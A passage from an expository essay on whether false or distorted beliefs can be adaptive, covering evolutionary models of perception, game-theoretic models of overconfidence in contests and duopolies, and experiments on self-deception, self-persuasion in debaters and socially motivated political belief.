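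Berke and colleagues tested this with a genetic algorithm, which simulates evolution. Each of 1,000 agents saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green, with the colours initially assigned at random. In each of 100 rounds, an agent had between two and eleven amounts to choose from. It knew which payoff function applied in that round, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and took something of that colour. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total payoffs, and each of the eleven colours had a 0.1% chance of flipping in an offspring. An agent counted as veridical if a single cutoff amount separated its reds from its greens. The researchers excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, since those trivially favour veridical perception.

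They varied the number of payoff functions from 1 to 2,000 and ran each version 1,000 times for 1,500 generations. With one function, the most common type of agent at the end was veridical in 8% of runs, mostly because the payoffs happened to be highest near one end of the scale. That share rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

Having two thousand goals is less demanding than it sounds, because many of these randomly chosen functions were nearly the same. Berke and colleagues ran further simulations with just two functions and varied how much they overlapped. About 10% of runs produced veridical agents when the functions were almost identical, 91% did when they overlapped by half, and all did when they overlapped by a tenth. The variety of goals therefore matters more than the number. Berke and colleagues concede that interface theory might suit an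 animal with very few goals, such as a dung beetle.

### Which distinctions are worth keeping

Dalla Riva's 2026 preprint *Between Interface and Truth* derives exactly which differences an animal should perceive. A simulation can leave this open even if it shows that more varied goals make perception more veridical. Dalla Riva assumes a finite number of world states, each assigned to a percept, and the animal uses the same assignment for every task. A task gives each state a payoff. The animal estimates the payoff from its percept, and its loss is the average squared error of these estimates.

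For two states *w* and *v*, let f(w) and f(v) be their payoffs on a task *f*. Dalla Riva defines the squared distance between the states as

the average over all tasks of [f(w) − f(v)]².

The average gives more weight to tasks that are more frequent or more important. If it is above zero, the tasks *separate* the two states. Salinity levels 3 and 9 both have a payoff of 10 for the frog's eggs, so breeding alone does not separate them. For feeding, their payoffs are 16 and 4. If the two tasks are equally common, the squared distance between these levels is (0 + 144)/2 = 72, and a frog that sees them as the same colour will misjudge the payoff from feeding.

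Dalla Riva calls perception ecologically veridical if two states share a percept only when they have the same payoff on every one of the animal's tasks. His main theorem is that perception has zero loss exactly when it is ecologically veridical. The best estimate for a percept is the average payoff of the states that produce it, and the loss is the variance around that average. This variance is zero on every task only if all the states behind a percept have the same payoff on each task. An animal therefore needs at least one percept for each group of states with matching payoffs, and adding a task can split these groups but not merge them. A frog that only lays eggs needs six percepts, because levels 1 and 11 can share one, as can 2 and 10, and so on up to level 6, which needs its own. If the frog also looks for larvae, it needs all eleven.

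Both sides' results follow from this. With only one task, an animal can merge all the states that have equal payoffs without losing any payoff, even if the states differ in other ways. Dalla Riva points out that an animal that perceives every difference would do equally well if it had enough percepts. Selection then favours neither the interface nor the more detailed perception, and which one spreads depends on mutation. Grouping states by payoff has an advantage when percepts are scarce, as they were for our frog. The animal then does best by merging the states that are closest together by Dalla Riva's measure, giving more weight to common states. With many varied tasks and one fixed set of percepts, most pairs of states are far apart, and merging them loses a lot of payoff.

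Dalla Riva's own simulations suggest that full veridicality is hard to reach even when there are enough percepts. He gave agents eleven states, eleven percepts and one of six families of tasks. When the tasks clearly separated every pair of states, about 63% of agents ended up perceiving all the differences. About 17% did in the next best family, and close to none did in the other four. In those four, some pairs of states differed so little in payoff that mutation erased the distinctions faster than selection could restore them. The number of tasks per generation made almost no difference within a family, which agrees with Berke and colleagues' finding about variety.

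The work is a preprint, so referees may not have checked the proofs. It defines fitness as a constant minus the estimation error, so an animal gains fitness by estimating payoffs more precisely even when the added precision wouldn't change what it does. The model may therefore exaggerate how strongly selection favours fine distinctions. However, the result about which percepts are best does not depend on natural selection being the process that finds them, and a later section covers related theorems about artificial agents.

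Dalla Riva credits the psychologist Barton Anderson with identifying the central issue in 2015. Anderson's objection to interface theory was that animals have to keep themselves in balance during their own lifetimes. An animal whose percepts track only payoff can tell that its salt level is wrong but not whether it is too high or too low, so it doesn't know whether to look for water or salt. Even a single need can therefore favour percepts that preserve order, if the animal has to correct errors in both directions.

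### Is leaving something out a kind of falsehood?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, another critic of the theory in 2015, objected to how interface theorists characterise veridicality. One objection of this kind is that nobody can tell whether a percept is accurate without knowing what it represents. If one of the payoff frog's colours means "good for eggs", that colour is accurate whenever the frog sees it in a pool at level 5, 6 or 7. The same question arose with the prey animal whose alarm could mean either "20 feet away" or "close enough to run from".

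*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives two replies to this objection, without naming anyone who has made it. The first is that its proofs don't assume that percepts represent anything. The second is that an error-correcting code can detect a corrupted message without information about what the message means. Neither reply is convincing. A percept that represents nothing can be more or less useful, but it can't be false. An error-correcting code works only because the sender and receiver have agreed in advance which strings of symbols are allowed. To call a percept corrupted, we would need a similar rule about what it ought to correspond to, and interface theorists and their critics disagree about that rule.

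Omission alone cannot make perception false, even by the interface theorists' standard. They allow that veridical perception may be incomplete, and the veridical agents in the simulations by Berke and colleagues saw five or six different amounts as a single colour. Interface theorists object to the scrambled order, but that misleads only an animal that treats the colours as a guide to the order. Our payoff frog doesn't do this, and when it looks for larvae, it correctly expects an average payoff of 10 from every colour. It is badly informed about salinity but has no misbelief about it. It does better at breeding because it has only three percepts and uses them to distinguish what matters to its eggs. Its advantage therefore comes from the limit on how much it can perceive. A frog with eleven percepts could see every level and breed at least as well.

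Interface theorists have a more radical argument that perception misleads us. Perceived loudness rises with sound pressure, but they don't accept this as evidence that hearing preserves a real order. They argue that people also perceive the pressure reading, so the match shows only that two kinds of observation agree. Anderson accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks it makes no sense to compare perception with a world beyond all observation. For him, perception is veridical to the extent that the distinctions we perceive match those we find by other kinds of measurement, and by that test much of perception does well.

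Interface theory may also undermine itself. If organisms and resources are only icons, its proponents can hardly rely on evolutionary biology to prove it. (The philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument about evolution and the reliability of belief, discussed in a later section, raises a related problem.) Interface theorists answer that they need only the abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which could operate in a world without DNA or organisms. But they cannot learn from that process alone which payoffs peak in the middle, so they rely on facts about oxygen and blood glucose from ordinary science. Their models also begin with a list of world states, and show that an animal may do well to ignore or rearrange some of the differences between them. Nothing in the models bears on whether space, time and objects belong on the list.

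## Overconfidence in contests and in markets

McKay and Dennett accepted only one candidate for adaptive misbelief, positive illusions, the best known of which is an inflated view of one's abilities. There are two main arguments that overconfidence can benefit people in contests, even though those who overrate their strength will start fights that they lose. One is that overconfidence makes up for too much caution, even if rivals know nothing about it. The other is that rivals who know about it will back off.

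### A contest over a prize

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each suffers a loss of *c*, and the stronger takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

Each individual claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger than her rival. She misjudges her rival's strength by an amount *e*, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and adds a fixed bias *k* to her own. She is overconfident if *k* is positive, unbiased if it is zero, and underconfident if it is negative. Only the comparison matters, so underrating every rival by 0.5 has the same effect as overrating oneself by 0.5. Nobody can see anyone else's bias, so the model leaves out any benefit from persuading an audience, which the next section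 covers.

Suppose that r = 2, c = 1 and e = 0.5, and that a player is stronger than her unbiased rival by 0.3. Half the time she overrates him by 0.5, so he seems stronger by 0.2, and if she is unbiased she doesn't claim the prize. He claims it half the time, when he underrates her. Claiming earns her 2 if he stays out and 1 if he fights, or 1.5 on average. An unbiased player claims only half the time and so averages 0.75, while a player with k = 0.5 always claims and averages 1.5.

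A player who is actually weaker than her rival by 0.7 never claims if she is unbiased, and gets 0. With k = 0.5, she claims whenever she underrates him, which is half the time. He always claims too, so she loses the fight and gets −1. Her average payoff is −0.5.

The overall effect of the bias depends on how common these cases are. Johnson and Fowler assume that the gap in strength between two random individuals follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The bias helps when the player is stronger by less than 0.5, which happens in 19% of contests, and hurts when she is weaker by between 0.5 and 1, which happens in 15%. It makes no difference otherwise. On average, she earns about 0.07 more per contest than an unbiased player would.

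Johnson and Fowler then let biases evolve, with more successful individuals leaving more descendants or attracting more imitators. The outcome depends on how large the prize is relative to what contestants lose by fighting.

| r/c | Populations that resist invasion |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident, with k = e |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident (k = e) and underconfident (k = −e) individuals; or, if e is small enough, an unbiased population |
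| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident, with k = −e; or, for moderate e, a mixture of unbiased and very underconfident (k = −2e) individuals |

In the mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, the overconfident share is (3*r* − *c*)/(*r* + 2*c*), where *r* is the prize and *c* is the cost of a fight. This share is two-thirds when the prize equals the cost. Once *e* is above about 1.34, an unbiased population cannot last at any ratio of prize to cost.

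These results come from what Johnson and Fowler call the binomial model, in which all errors are the same size. In a second version, the errors vary in size and follow a normal distribution. Overconfidence then does better whenever r/c is above about 0.7, and underconfidence does better below that. An unbiased population is stable only if the ratio is exactly at this threshold. The threshold stays near 0.7 with three contestants. It falls to 0.6 if winners' costs are 80% of losers' costs, and to 0.45 if they are 20%.

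Overconfidence has an upper limit in this model. In the binomial version, someone who seems weaker than a rival by more than *e* is certainly weaker, and an overconfident rival will certainly claim the resource, so a bias larger than *e* only adds lost fights. Johnson and Fowler compare this with the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict in which Hawks always fight for a resource and Doves always retreat. In Johnson and Fowler's terms, Hawks are infinitely overconfident and Doves are infinitely underconfident. Individuals with a moderate bias can invade a population of either, because they avoid the most hopeless of the fights that Hawks enter and take the prizes that Doves leave.

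### What an accurate contestant would do

The unbiased player in this model estimates strength correctly on average, but she wrongly treats each estimate as exact. She claims the prize only if the estimate puts her ahead, even though a valuable prize can be worth claiming at poor odds.

A player whose rival seems stronger by 0.2 is in fact either stronger than her rival by 0.3 or weaker by 0.7. These are the two players from the example, and neither can tell which one she is. An agent who knows how large her errors are can still work out whether to claim. If the two possibilities were equally likely, claiming against an unbiased rival would earn (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25 on average, so she should claim. Because small gaps in strength are more common than large ones, her correct credence that she is the stronger is 55%, which raises her expected payoff to 0.37.

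An agent who does this calculation for every apparent gap makes the best choice in each case, so no fixed bias can beat her. Johnson and Fowler partly anticipate this point in their supplement, where they argue that overconfident individuals behave *as if* they were calculating the expected payoff of a claim and comparing it with the reward they require for taking a risk.

There is a slip in their calculation, and it matters here. For someone who seems weaker by less than *e* and faces an overconfident rival, the supplement gives the expected payoff from claiming as r/4 − 3c/4. The model actually allows four cases, which the supplement treats as equally likely: two lost fights, one won fight and one unopposed claim. Their average is

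(−c − c + (r − c) + r)/4 = r/2 − 3c/4.

By the printed formula, claiming loses on average unless the prize is worth more than three times the cost. An accurate agent would then need a taste for risk to match the overconfident one when r = 2. By the corrected formula, claiming gains whenever r/c is above 3/2, which is exactly where overconfidence takes over the population. An accurate agent with no special liking for risk would therefore make the same choices. (If she also allowed for small gaps being more common, she would occasionally choose differently and do slightly better.)

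So the false belief helps here by making up for a poor rule for turning beliefs into action, as it did for the animal with the fixed 50% threshold. Johnson and Fowler defend the bias as a shortcut that may have used fewer resources, been faster or been easier to evolve than a full calculation. That is plausible, but it means the benefit comes from saving the resources that thinking uses.

A shortcut also goes wrong when conditions change. Suppose the prize falls from 2 to 0.25 while everyone keeps the bias of 0.5 that suited the larger prize. Each individual now loses about 0.22 per contest, whereas individuals in a population with k = −0.5 would each gain 0.08. Johnson and Fowler suggest that, similarly, a bias that helped people when fighting did little harm relative to what was at stake may now be harmful in war and personal violence.

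### When everyone is overconfident

Overconfidence can leave a population worse off even where it is the winning strategy. With r = 2, c = 1 and e = 0.5, the average payoffs to the player named on the left are as follows.

| | Unbiased rival | Overconfident rival (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased player | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Overconfident player (k = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.66 |

An overconfident player does better than an unbiased one against either type of rival, but two overconfident players earn less than two unbiased ones, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The loss comes from fighting, which happens in 34% of contests between overconfident players and 10% of contests between unbiased ones. Unbiased pairs leave the prize unclaimed 10% of the time, which overconfident pairs never do, but the resulting loss is smaller than the loss from the extra fights.

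More accurate beliefs would not necessarily bring peace. An accurate agent who weighed the prize against the cost of fighting would also claim the prize when she seemed slightly weaker than her rival, so she would get into many of the same fights as an overconfident agent. Johnson and Fowler find that more valuable prizes lead to more conflict, and they compare this with the behavior of animals that normally settle disputes by display but fight to the death when enough is at stake.

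### A bias that rivals can see

Economists have long disagreed about whether markets punish overconfidence. *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, a laboratory study of trading, traces one side of the dispute to Alchian's 1950 argument that people who depart from rationality earn less, and so either learn better or give way to more rational competitors. On the other side, *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) models two speculators who trade on private information. An overconfident trader, who thinks his information is more precise than it is, can earn more than an accurate rival and more than he would if he were accurate himself. Kyle and Wang explain this by comparing overconfidence to a commitment device in a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose their output at the same time.

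For example, suppose that two firms form a duopoly, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm earns most by making (12 − *y*)/2 units if its rival makes *y*. When both firms know the facts, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose firm A believes that the price is 15 minus total output, and firm B knows both the true figure and A's mistake. If B makes y units, A wants to make (15 − y)/2. B expects A to overproduce, so it cuts its own output to avoid driving the price down further. A makes 6 units and B makes 3, and the price is 3. A earns 18 and B earns 9, so A's error has raised its own profit by 2 at B's expense.

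If both firms hold the false belief and each knows that the other does, each produces 5 units, the price falls to 2, and each earns 10. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, since a firm whose rival holds the belief earns 10 by holding it too and only 9 by being accurate. In Kyle and Wang's model, two investment funds face the same dilemma for some parameter values, and both hire overconfident managers.

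The belief benefits A only if B knows about it. If B takes A to be accurate, B makes 4 units. A then makes 5.5 and earns 13.75, which is 2.25 less than an accurate firm would earn. If A met many such rivals, the belief would raise A's average profit only if more than about 53% of them knew about it. For the milder error of believing that the figure is 13, the threshold is about 18%.

An accurate A could also earn 18 if it could commit itself to making 6 units before B chose. But B has no reason to trust a mere promise, because it can foresee that if it cut its output to 3, an accurate A would do best to make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. A false belief removes the temptation to break the promise, because A then sincerely wants to make 6.

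A contract can have the same effect. Suppose A's owner hires a manager with accurate beliefs and rewards her for profit plus a bonus of 3 for every unit sold. Her best output is (15 − y)/2, the same as the deluded firm's. If B can see the contract, it responds as it did to the deluded firm, and A again makes a profit of 18 before paying the manager. A needs a reason, visible to B, to produce more than an accurate profit-maximiser would, and a false belief is only one such reason.

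### Why a little distortion so often helps

Distorted beliefs can also help players in games other than the duopoly. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that for almost every game, and almost every way of distorting how a player sees her own payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits her if others can observe it. Their games let players vary their actions continuously, as firms can vary output.

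The proof separates two effects of a bias. The direct effect is that the player moves away from her best action, and the indirect effect is that other players change what they do. Suppose A believes that the figure in our duopoly is 12.3, so it makes 4.2 units instead of 4. If B stayed at 4, A's profit would fall from 16 to 15.96. The loss is small because A's profit curve is almost flat near its peak. But B responds by cutting its output to 3.9, which raises A's profit to 16.38. For a small enough bias, the indirect effect nearly always outweighs the direct one, and it is a gain if the bias is in the right direction.

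Overconfidence doesn't always help. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, derive a rule for whether optimism or pessimism is the useful bias. In the duopoly, B's output hurts A, B produces less when A produces more, and optimism makes A produce more, so optimism helps A. Pessimism helps when two people work on a joint project and each benefits from the other's effort but does less when the other does more. Someone known to think that hard work is hardly worth it will do less, which leads her partner to do more.

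Heifetz and colleagues also give conditions under which evolution settles on a single level of bias, and our duopoly meets them. If firms with higher profits multiply, all firms end up believing that the price is 14.4 minus total output, and each earns 11.52. A firm with accurate beliefs would earn only 10.24 among them, so it cannot spread. Profits therefore select against accuracy here, even though each firm would earn 16 if all had accurate beliefs.

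However, the theorem covers any distortion of a player's objectives, including altruism, spite and concern for status, and a spiteful person need not be wrong about anything. The theorem's main version also assumes that players see each other's dispositions perfectly. For imperfect observation, Heifetz and colleagues have no equally general result, but they give an example in which some distortion still survives.

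*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* discusses another weakness of such models: mimics can invade a population that behaves inefficiently. In the duopoly, a mimic would know the true price but make 5 units whenever it met a firm that believed in 15, and would earn 10, as the believers do. When two mimics met and recognised each other, each could make only 3 units, which would raise the price to 6 and earn them 18 each. The false belief would then die out. But mimicry is more complicated, and if that complexity lowers the organism's fitness or the firm's profit enough, the simpler bias may survive.

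### Overconfidence outside the models

Heifetz and colleagues cite studies that found overconfidence among judges, physicians, engineers, entrepreneurs, negotiators, securities analysts and managers. Johnson and Fowler regard the psychological evidence of widespread overconfidence as what their model predicts. But a bias need not be beneficial just because it is common. Their model also predicts underconfidence when the harm from fighting is large relative to the value of the prize, so a good test would have to measure the stakes as well as the confidence. It could check whether people become underconfident under those conditions and whether, as Johnson and Fowler predict, both biases grow as rivals become harder to judge.

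The best-known examples of overconfidence are disasters. Johnson and Fowler mention the First World War, the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and the financial crisis of 2008, all of which commentators have blamed on it. They argue that overconfidence could help on average and still attract attention only when it fails. That is a good reason not to judge a bias by its most famous failures, but it doesn't show that unnoticed successes made up for them. They also cite work by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman in which overconfident states outperformed others, but that work was a computer simulation.

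In laboratory experiments, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) linked overconfidence to excess entry, in which too many competitors join a market. This resembles the contest model's prediction that overconfident people will claim prizes they cannot win. The duopoly suggests that overconfidence might still help when rivals know about it. A large firm with a public reputation for expanding at any price may persuade others to stay small. A private investor who trades anonymously gets no such benefit from overrating her information, because nobody knows about her confidence or backs off in response.

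## Believing one's own exaggeration in order to persuade others

In the duopoly, firm A's false belief raised its profit because its rival knew that the belief was false. Confidence can also benefit a person because other people assume it is justified. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more successfully. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011).

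Von Hippel and Trivers argue that someone who believes her own falsehood has three advantages over a liar. She doesn't show the signs of conscious deception, she avoids the mental effort of telling one story while hiding another, and people may punish her less if they find out, because she made an honest mistake. A person who overrates herself can also display more confidence than her abilities justify, which von Hippel and Trivers think has many social benefits.

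Suppose a speaker gains 100 if her listener accepts an exaggeration and loses 50 if he catches her lying. If he catches one lie in ten, she gains 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 on average by lying. If she believes the exaggeration, she never gives herself away and gains 100. The belief is worth having if she loses less than 15 from it in the rest of her life. If the listener catches only one lie in fifty, she gains 97 on average by lying, and the belief is worth having only if she loses less than 3 from it.

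Ordinary wishful thinking also produces flattering beliefs. If people overrate themselves because it feels good or reduces anxiety, they should do so whether or not they have anyone to persuade. Trivers's hypothesis predicts that people's private beliefs become more biased when they expect to have to persuade someone, that the bias favours whatever they have to argue for, and that the biased belief makes them more persuasive.

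### Paid to persuade

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the first and last of these predictions with 288 people in Munich. Participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 in short face-to-face interviews by convincing "employers" that they had done well on the test. The other half, who would play the employers, did not yet know about the interviews.

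All the participants then stated privately how likely they were to be in the top two of their group. The researchers paid them in a way that rewarded honesty. Each person's answer determined whether she would bet on being in the top two or take a lottery with a known chance of winning the same €3 prize. Suppose she thinks her chance of being in the top two is 60% but states 80%. If the lottery has a 70% chance of winning, her answer commits her to the bet on herself, which she thinks is less likely to win.

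The contestants' average credence that they were in the top two was 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. Half of all participants were in the top two, so the average should have been 50%. Participants with no prospect of persuading anyone were therefore already overconfident by about eight points, and that prospect added about four more.

That difference was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out one very pessimistic person who did not know about the interviews. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. The researchers also checked whether contestants became more confident because they were looking forward to the money or wanted to feel less guilty about lying, and found no evidence of either.

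To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave the contestants feedback that was right only three-quarters of the time. Some contestants who had done equally well therefore received different feedback, which made some of them more confident than others by chance. In the interviews, each contestant stated in one sentence the probability that she was in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study her. The employers then estimated that probability themselves and were paid for accuracy. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57.

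At that rate, the four to six points of confidence that people gained from expecting to persuade would raise an employer's estimate by only one or two points. But if all lottery chances were equally likely, a four-point rise in everyone's confidence would cost each person only about one cent in expected winnings from the €3 prize, while one extra percentage point in the chance of winning the €15 was worth 15 cents.

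A contestant could also have stated a high number without believing it. Among contestants with equal private confidence, those who claimed ten points more got estimates about three points higher, so bluffing may have worked too. But when the researchers allowed for the stated number, the effect of private confidence on the estimates fell only from 0.32 to 0.29 points per point. This suggests that most of the effect came from something else, such as facial expression or tone of voice. Schwardmann and van der Weele describe the verbal and non-verbal channels as roughly equal in importance, but such a small drop does not fit that description well. The contestants chose their own numbers, so this evidence is weaker than that from the random feedback.

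In a third of the sessions, employers took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying. If employers were judging sincerity from contestants' faces, this training should have made sincerity more valuable. But very few contestants in those sessions happened to receive misleading feedback, so the researchers could not separate the effect of confidence from that of ability and drew no conclusion.

An important remaining objection is that in most laboratory studies, people detect lies only slightly better than chance. They disbelieve honest speakers almost as often as liars, so sincerity would give a speaker little protection. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that these studies may underestimate how well people detect lies in ordinary life, where a deceiver may have to fool a spouse, a professional recruiter or a loan officer.

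### Arguing for an assigned side

Organisers of debating competitions randomly assign debaters to a side and give them 15 minutes to prepare, so researchers can see how having to argue for a position affects what debaters believe. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions.

Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements favoring one side were true. One statement, for a debate on free movement in the European Union, was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters also estimated the probability that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. For each answer that counted, their chance of winning a cash prize was one minus the Brier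 score, so they had the best chance of winning if they reported what they actually believed.

Before debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups had the same average beliefs about the facts. After preparing, those who had to argue for the motion gave facts that favoured it a probability 7 points higher than their opponents did. They were also 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, the gap in factual beliefs was 5 points and the gap in confidence was 8. Most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but just as much about which side would win.

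These results support the prediction that people's beliefs shift towards whatever they have to argue for. They fit the rest of Trivers's hypothesis less well. Everyone at a debating competition knows that sides are assigned at random, so nobody should take a debater's conviction as evidence that she is right or punish her for insincerity. Debaters whose beliefs already matched their side got only slightly higher marks, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

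Perhaps debaters carry over a habit that helps them in ordinary arguments. Or the bias could be a by-product of preparing a case. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance produced 14% of the bias about facts and 44% of the bias about which side would win. A debater who forgets she was looking mainly for arguments on one side will overrate that side, even if this never helps her persuade anyone. The bias could also be wishful thinking, since a debater who wants to win has a reason to hope her side has the better case.

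The two gaps were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the effect in the Munich experiments. Some older laboratory studies of bargaining found much larger effects. In one, from 1995, people negotiated a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit, and those who knew their side before reading the evidence disagreed more about what was fair. A 2019 replication found effects about half as large.

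### Status and exposure

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) studied written persuasion. People who expected to persuade others of their test performance overestimated it more, looked for feedback that was likely to flatter them, and were more persuasive because of their added confidence. The overestimate rose by only about two-thirds of a correct answer, on a scale that went up to 31. Readers could not see whether a writer was nervous, so confidence must have helped in another way, perhaps by leading people to make bolder claims, though writers can make such claims without believing them.

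Overconfidence may also raise a person's standing in a group. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012) found that people rated their own abilities more highly after the researchers prompted them to want status. In another experiment, the researchers raised some participants' confidence and found that those participants' partners gave them more status. This fits Trivers's hypothesis, although partners can respond only to what they see and hear, so someone who convincingly faked confidence should do equally well.

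Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when people discover that someone was overconfident. At first, observers preferred confident people to cautious ones. Once they learned how everyone had performed, they thought less of people who had made overconfident claims than of people who had been cautious. People who had shown confidence only through their manner kept their advantage. So sincerity may protect a speaker from looking like a liar but still leave her looking like a poor judge of herself. The safest strategy in these experiments was to appear confident without saying anything that others could check, which does not require a false belief.

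Audiences may also learn to discount confidence. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object in *Protesting too much* that von Hippel and Trivers ignore whether listeners will find self-deceptive speech credible. Suppose that every job candidate overstates her chance of success by ten points, and that employers know this and subtract ten. Nobody gains from the exaggeration, but an accurate candidate looks ten points worse than she is. Candidates then need the false belief just to keep up with one another, as the firms in the duopoly did.

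McKay and colleagues prefer to explain self-deception as self-signalling, in which people say flattering things partly to convince themselves. They think this explains why some self-deceivers repeat their claims almost as a ritual, and why they often don't believe what they say. That is a problem for Trivers's hypothesis, because a speaker who doesn't believe her own words loses the advantages of sincerity.

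### Decisions without an audience

A belief adopted to persuade others can also affect the believer's private decisions. Suppose a saleswoman convinces herself that a fund has a 70% chance of beating the market, when the true chance is 40%. Her sincerity earns her an extra €500 in commission. She then bets her own money on the fund at even odds. She expects to gain €40 for every €100 she stakes, but on average she loses €20. Her false belief leaves her better off on average only if she stakes less than €2,500.

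Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that self-persuasion cost debaters about 19 cents in expected winnings when the prize was €5, and about €2 when it was €50. They compared the debaters with adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue. The adjudicators may also have been better informed in other ways, so self-persuasion may not explain the whole difference.

The losses may be larger in finance. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research in which financial advisers privately invested in underperforming funds that they earned commission for selling. In another study, sales staff at mortgage providers did worse with their own property investments than other staff and non-specialists. Both findings are consistent with salespeople coming to believe their own pitch. However, people who already like a product may also be more willing to sell it, and Schwardmann and colleagues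 acknowledge other possible explanations.

Self-deceivers could avoid these losses if they kept an accurate belief for private use. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, Von Hippel and Trivers similarly suggest that the mind may hold conflicting information in conscious and unconscious memory, or in conscious and unconscious attitudes. If the accurate version guided all private decisions, self-deception would do little damage, but it would be hard to say that the person really believed the falsehood. The contestants in Munich gave inflated estimates even when their answers were confidential and errors could cost them money. If they still had a more accurate estimate, they did not use it when they bet on themselves.

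## Holding a false belief to stay in good standing with a group

The contestants in Munich who overrated themselves lost a little money when they bet on their own scores. A voter who is wrong about tariffs or nuclear waste usually loses nothing. Suppose that the better of two policies is worth $10,000 to her, and that her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding which policy wins. If a false belief makes her vote for the worse one, she loses on average

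$10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. Now suppose that everyone she knows holds the false belief, and that she would lose friends and customers worth $300 to her if she gave it up. The better policy would have to be worth $3 billion to her before the accurate belief paid for itself. These figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 300,000 to reverse the conclusion. They do count only her own money, though, and ignore what the policy is worth to anyone else.

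Good's theorem doesn't cover her case, because it assumes that other people don't respond to her belief. But her friends can respond only to what she says and does, so she could also keep them by pretending to hold the false belief.

### Three explanations

Economists have long used similar arithmetic to explain why voters know so little. According to a review from the Independent Institute, learning about policy takes effort and one vote almost never decides an election, so staying ignorant is rational. But someone who knows that she is ignorant should be unsure of her opinions. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that political and religious beliefs are often held very confidently and biased in a consistent direction. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001), he proposes that people value some beliefs for their own sake and are more irrational when their errors do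 them less harm, which he calls rational irrationality. Suppose a man would give up $5 to go on believing that foreign goods are shoddy. As a voter, he can keep the belief because it costs him only a tenth of a cent. If he runs a shop and the belief loses him $1,000 in sales, he will give it up.

Bennett and Friedman (2008), in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, object that this theory has voters knowingly choosing harmful policies. They think ordinary, unchosen ignorance explains the errors better. Caplan replied that their main disagreement with him was philosophical, since they consider even rational ignorance self-contradictory.

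The legal scholar Dan Kahan gives more weight to the influence of other people. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, he uses "identity-protective cognition" to mean people's tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to what their group believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that a person who reaches a conclusion her group considers wrong may lose her peers' trust and even her livelihood. They stress that few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on such questions people mostly follow the evidence.

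The philosopher Daniel Williams gives the broadest account in *Socially adaptive belief* (2021). He argues that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it, and that others often do reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. His examples include identity-protective cognition, positive illusions and people's invented explanations of their own behaviour. Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves to persuade others also fits this account.

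All three accounts could fit the same person, since people may enjoy a belief partly because their friends share it. But the accounts make different predictions about what would change her mind. If Caplan is right, she should become more accurate when her errors start to harm her, even if nobody is watching. If Williams is right, she should change her mind once her friends start to admire dissent. Kahan's account predicts that she will reason well about a new vaccine until it becomes a symbol of one party.

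### Why an absurd belief can show more loyalty

Williams also discusses signalling in *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A signal is an observable act that gives information about something hidden, such as loyalty. It is reliable if people who lack the hidden quality would be worse off for imitating the signal.

Suppose half the newcomers to a movement are committed to it and half are opportunists who will leave when it suits them. Acceptance is worth 100 to a committed newcomer and 20 to an opportunist. If the movement's doctrine is sensible, outsiders don't mind it, so both kinds of newcomer profess it and the members learn nothing about who is committed. If the doctrine is absurd, anyone who professes it loses 50 through outsiders' ridicule. A committed newcomer still gains 50 by professing it, but an opportunist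 would lose 30, so only committed newcomers profess it.

However, outsiders ridicule an insincere newcomer just as much as a sincere one. A committed member can therefore prove her loyalty while privately thinking the doctrine is nonsense. Believing it helps her only if other members can tell when she is pretending, or if pretending for years is too much work. The argument is a better explanation of why groups favour odd doctrines than of why anyone believes them.

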